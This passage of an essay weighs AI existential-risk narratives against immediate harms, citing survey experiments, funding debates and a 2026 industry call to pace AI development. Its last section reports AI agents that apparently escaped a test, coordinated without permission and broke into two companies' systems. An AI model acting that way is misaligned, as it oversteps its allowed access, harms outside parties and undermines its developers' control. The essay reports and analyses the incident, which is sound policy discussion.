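*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) makes the missing comparison for public opinion. It reports three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited online. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten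 real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the items differed in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every study included all three questions. In the third study, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

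Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second of these rises could easily be due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if reading about existential risks had distracted people from immediate harms.

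One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could also be due to chance.

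The experiments are evidence against a large effect on public concern, but they can't rule out a small one. In their results, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more exact claim than the paper's title. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The participants in the experiments were also members of the public who read a few headlines once. A foundation with 10 million dollars can worry equally about both risks and still have to divide the money, and a parliament may have time for only one AI bill a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between worrying about risks and dividing resources among them, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez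 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

There is less evidence about money. An article from the Future of Life Institute (2018) described funding for work on long-term risks and on present harms as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It said that the two attract different people, such as those who care most about the distant future and those who care most about social justice. But this was an advocate's impression from a time when the field was small. A better test would be whether funders cut their grants for present harms after they began to support work on extinction, compared with similar funders who never supported that work.

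### If progress does not run away

Doubts about a singularity weaken the argument that time is short more than the argument that the stakes are high. Blake Richards and colleagues, whose view Swoboda and colleagues discuss, think people would have many chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. It would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, and people could reconsider at each step towards that point. These steps would be years apart if progress were slow, but might be only weeks apart in an intelligence explosion.

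Slow progress would also make work on present harms more valuable. Suppose a reform prevents 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits a year. It would prevent 30,000 if society stayed much as it is for 30 years, but only 3,000 if superintelligence transformed society in three years.

But someone who doubts a singularity can't decide when to start preparing based only on the date they think most likely. Suppose preparation takes ten years and superintelligence will most likely arrive in 30, but there is a 10% chance of it arriving within 12. Waiting two years to start would leave a 10% chance of being too late, and waiting longer would increase that chance. Even a confident sceptic therefore has some reason to fund early preparation.

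New evidence should also change the date. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident, though it doesn't show runaway self-improvement.

Some catastrophes could happen without a singularity. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. A person or state could misuse such a system even if it weren't superintelligent and had no goals of its own.

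### If AI is inconsistent

Amodei's January warning relied on the image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz paraphrases as millions of AI systems "coordinating flawlessly". If copies of an AI often contradict one another or lose track of what they are doing, a takeover is less likely and work aimed only at preventing one is less valuable. Accidents would then make up more of the danger, as Hägele and colleagues argued.

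Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that accidents that could kill many people, such as an unintended nuclear strike, are more likely with flawed AI than with superintelligent AI.

Inconsistent faults are also harder to find. Suppose an AI controls the chemicals in a city's water supply. If it always adds too much chlorine when a sensor fails, engineers will see the fault the first time they test that case. If it does so in only 1% of sensor failures, it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 such tests. The city might install it and discover the fault when the sensor fails for the hundredth or thousandth time.

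If a superintelligent AI would have internal conflicts, the long-term danger would be more like the harm AI does now. People who work on present harms already use many of the measures that would help against it, such as reporting incidents, making companies liable and keeping a person in charge of critical systems. People who doubt that such an AI would be unified therefore have less to disagree about when they debate whether long-term risks or present harms should come first.

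Some critics go further and conclude that work on superintelligence isn't needed. In the version of this argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, so guarding against those failings is enough. The city that installed the water system after 100 tests would be an example. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every disaster counts as a human failing, this advice is too general to follow. Learning which failings matter most requires studying the worst cases, including those with a superintelligence. They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough.

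### How 2026 blurred the line

The Hugging Face incident was a present harm, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems. It was also a small example of what people had long feared from advanced AI, since the agents escaped from a test and worked together without permission. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. He later said developers might have to slow down so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

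On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon more than 1,200, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the "option to buy time" (statement quoted in Reece, 2026).

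The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the developers didn't ask for a pause. They reasoned that no single company or country can slow the research down alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each would gain most if it kept up its pace while the other slowed down. Unless each can check what the other is doing, neither will slow down.

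This partly answers the 2023 challenge that leaders who believed in the danger should shut down their data centres. A company that did so alone might only hand its lead to a rival. But every company can use the same reasoning as an excuse to carry on, and the signatories asked for tools they might use later. OpenAI supported the effort in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but said only that the world would need to slow AI down "at some point in the future".

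The word "long-term" also fits the dispute less well than it used to. Even under the AI Futures Project's proposal for a delay, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, when a child born in 2026 will be 14. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has a reason to care about superintelligence.

Stronger barriers around AI tests would protect companies like Hugging Face now, and developers would need them even more for a superintelligence. Making developers pay for break-ins by their agents would help the victims and give developers a reason to build those barriers. Other choices involve a trade-off. A regulator that can hire only ten more inspectors has to divide them between visiting AI laboratories and checking the software already used to decide who gets benefits.
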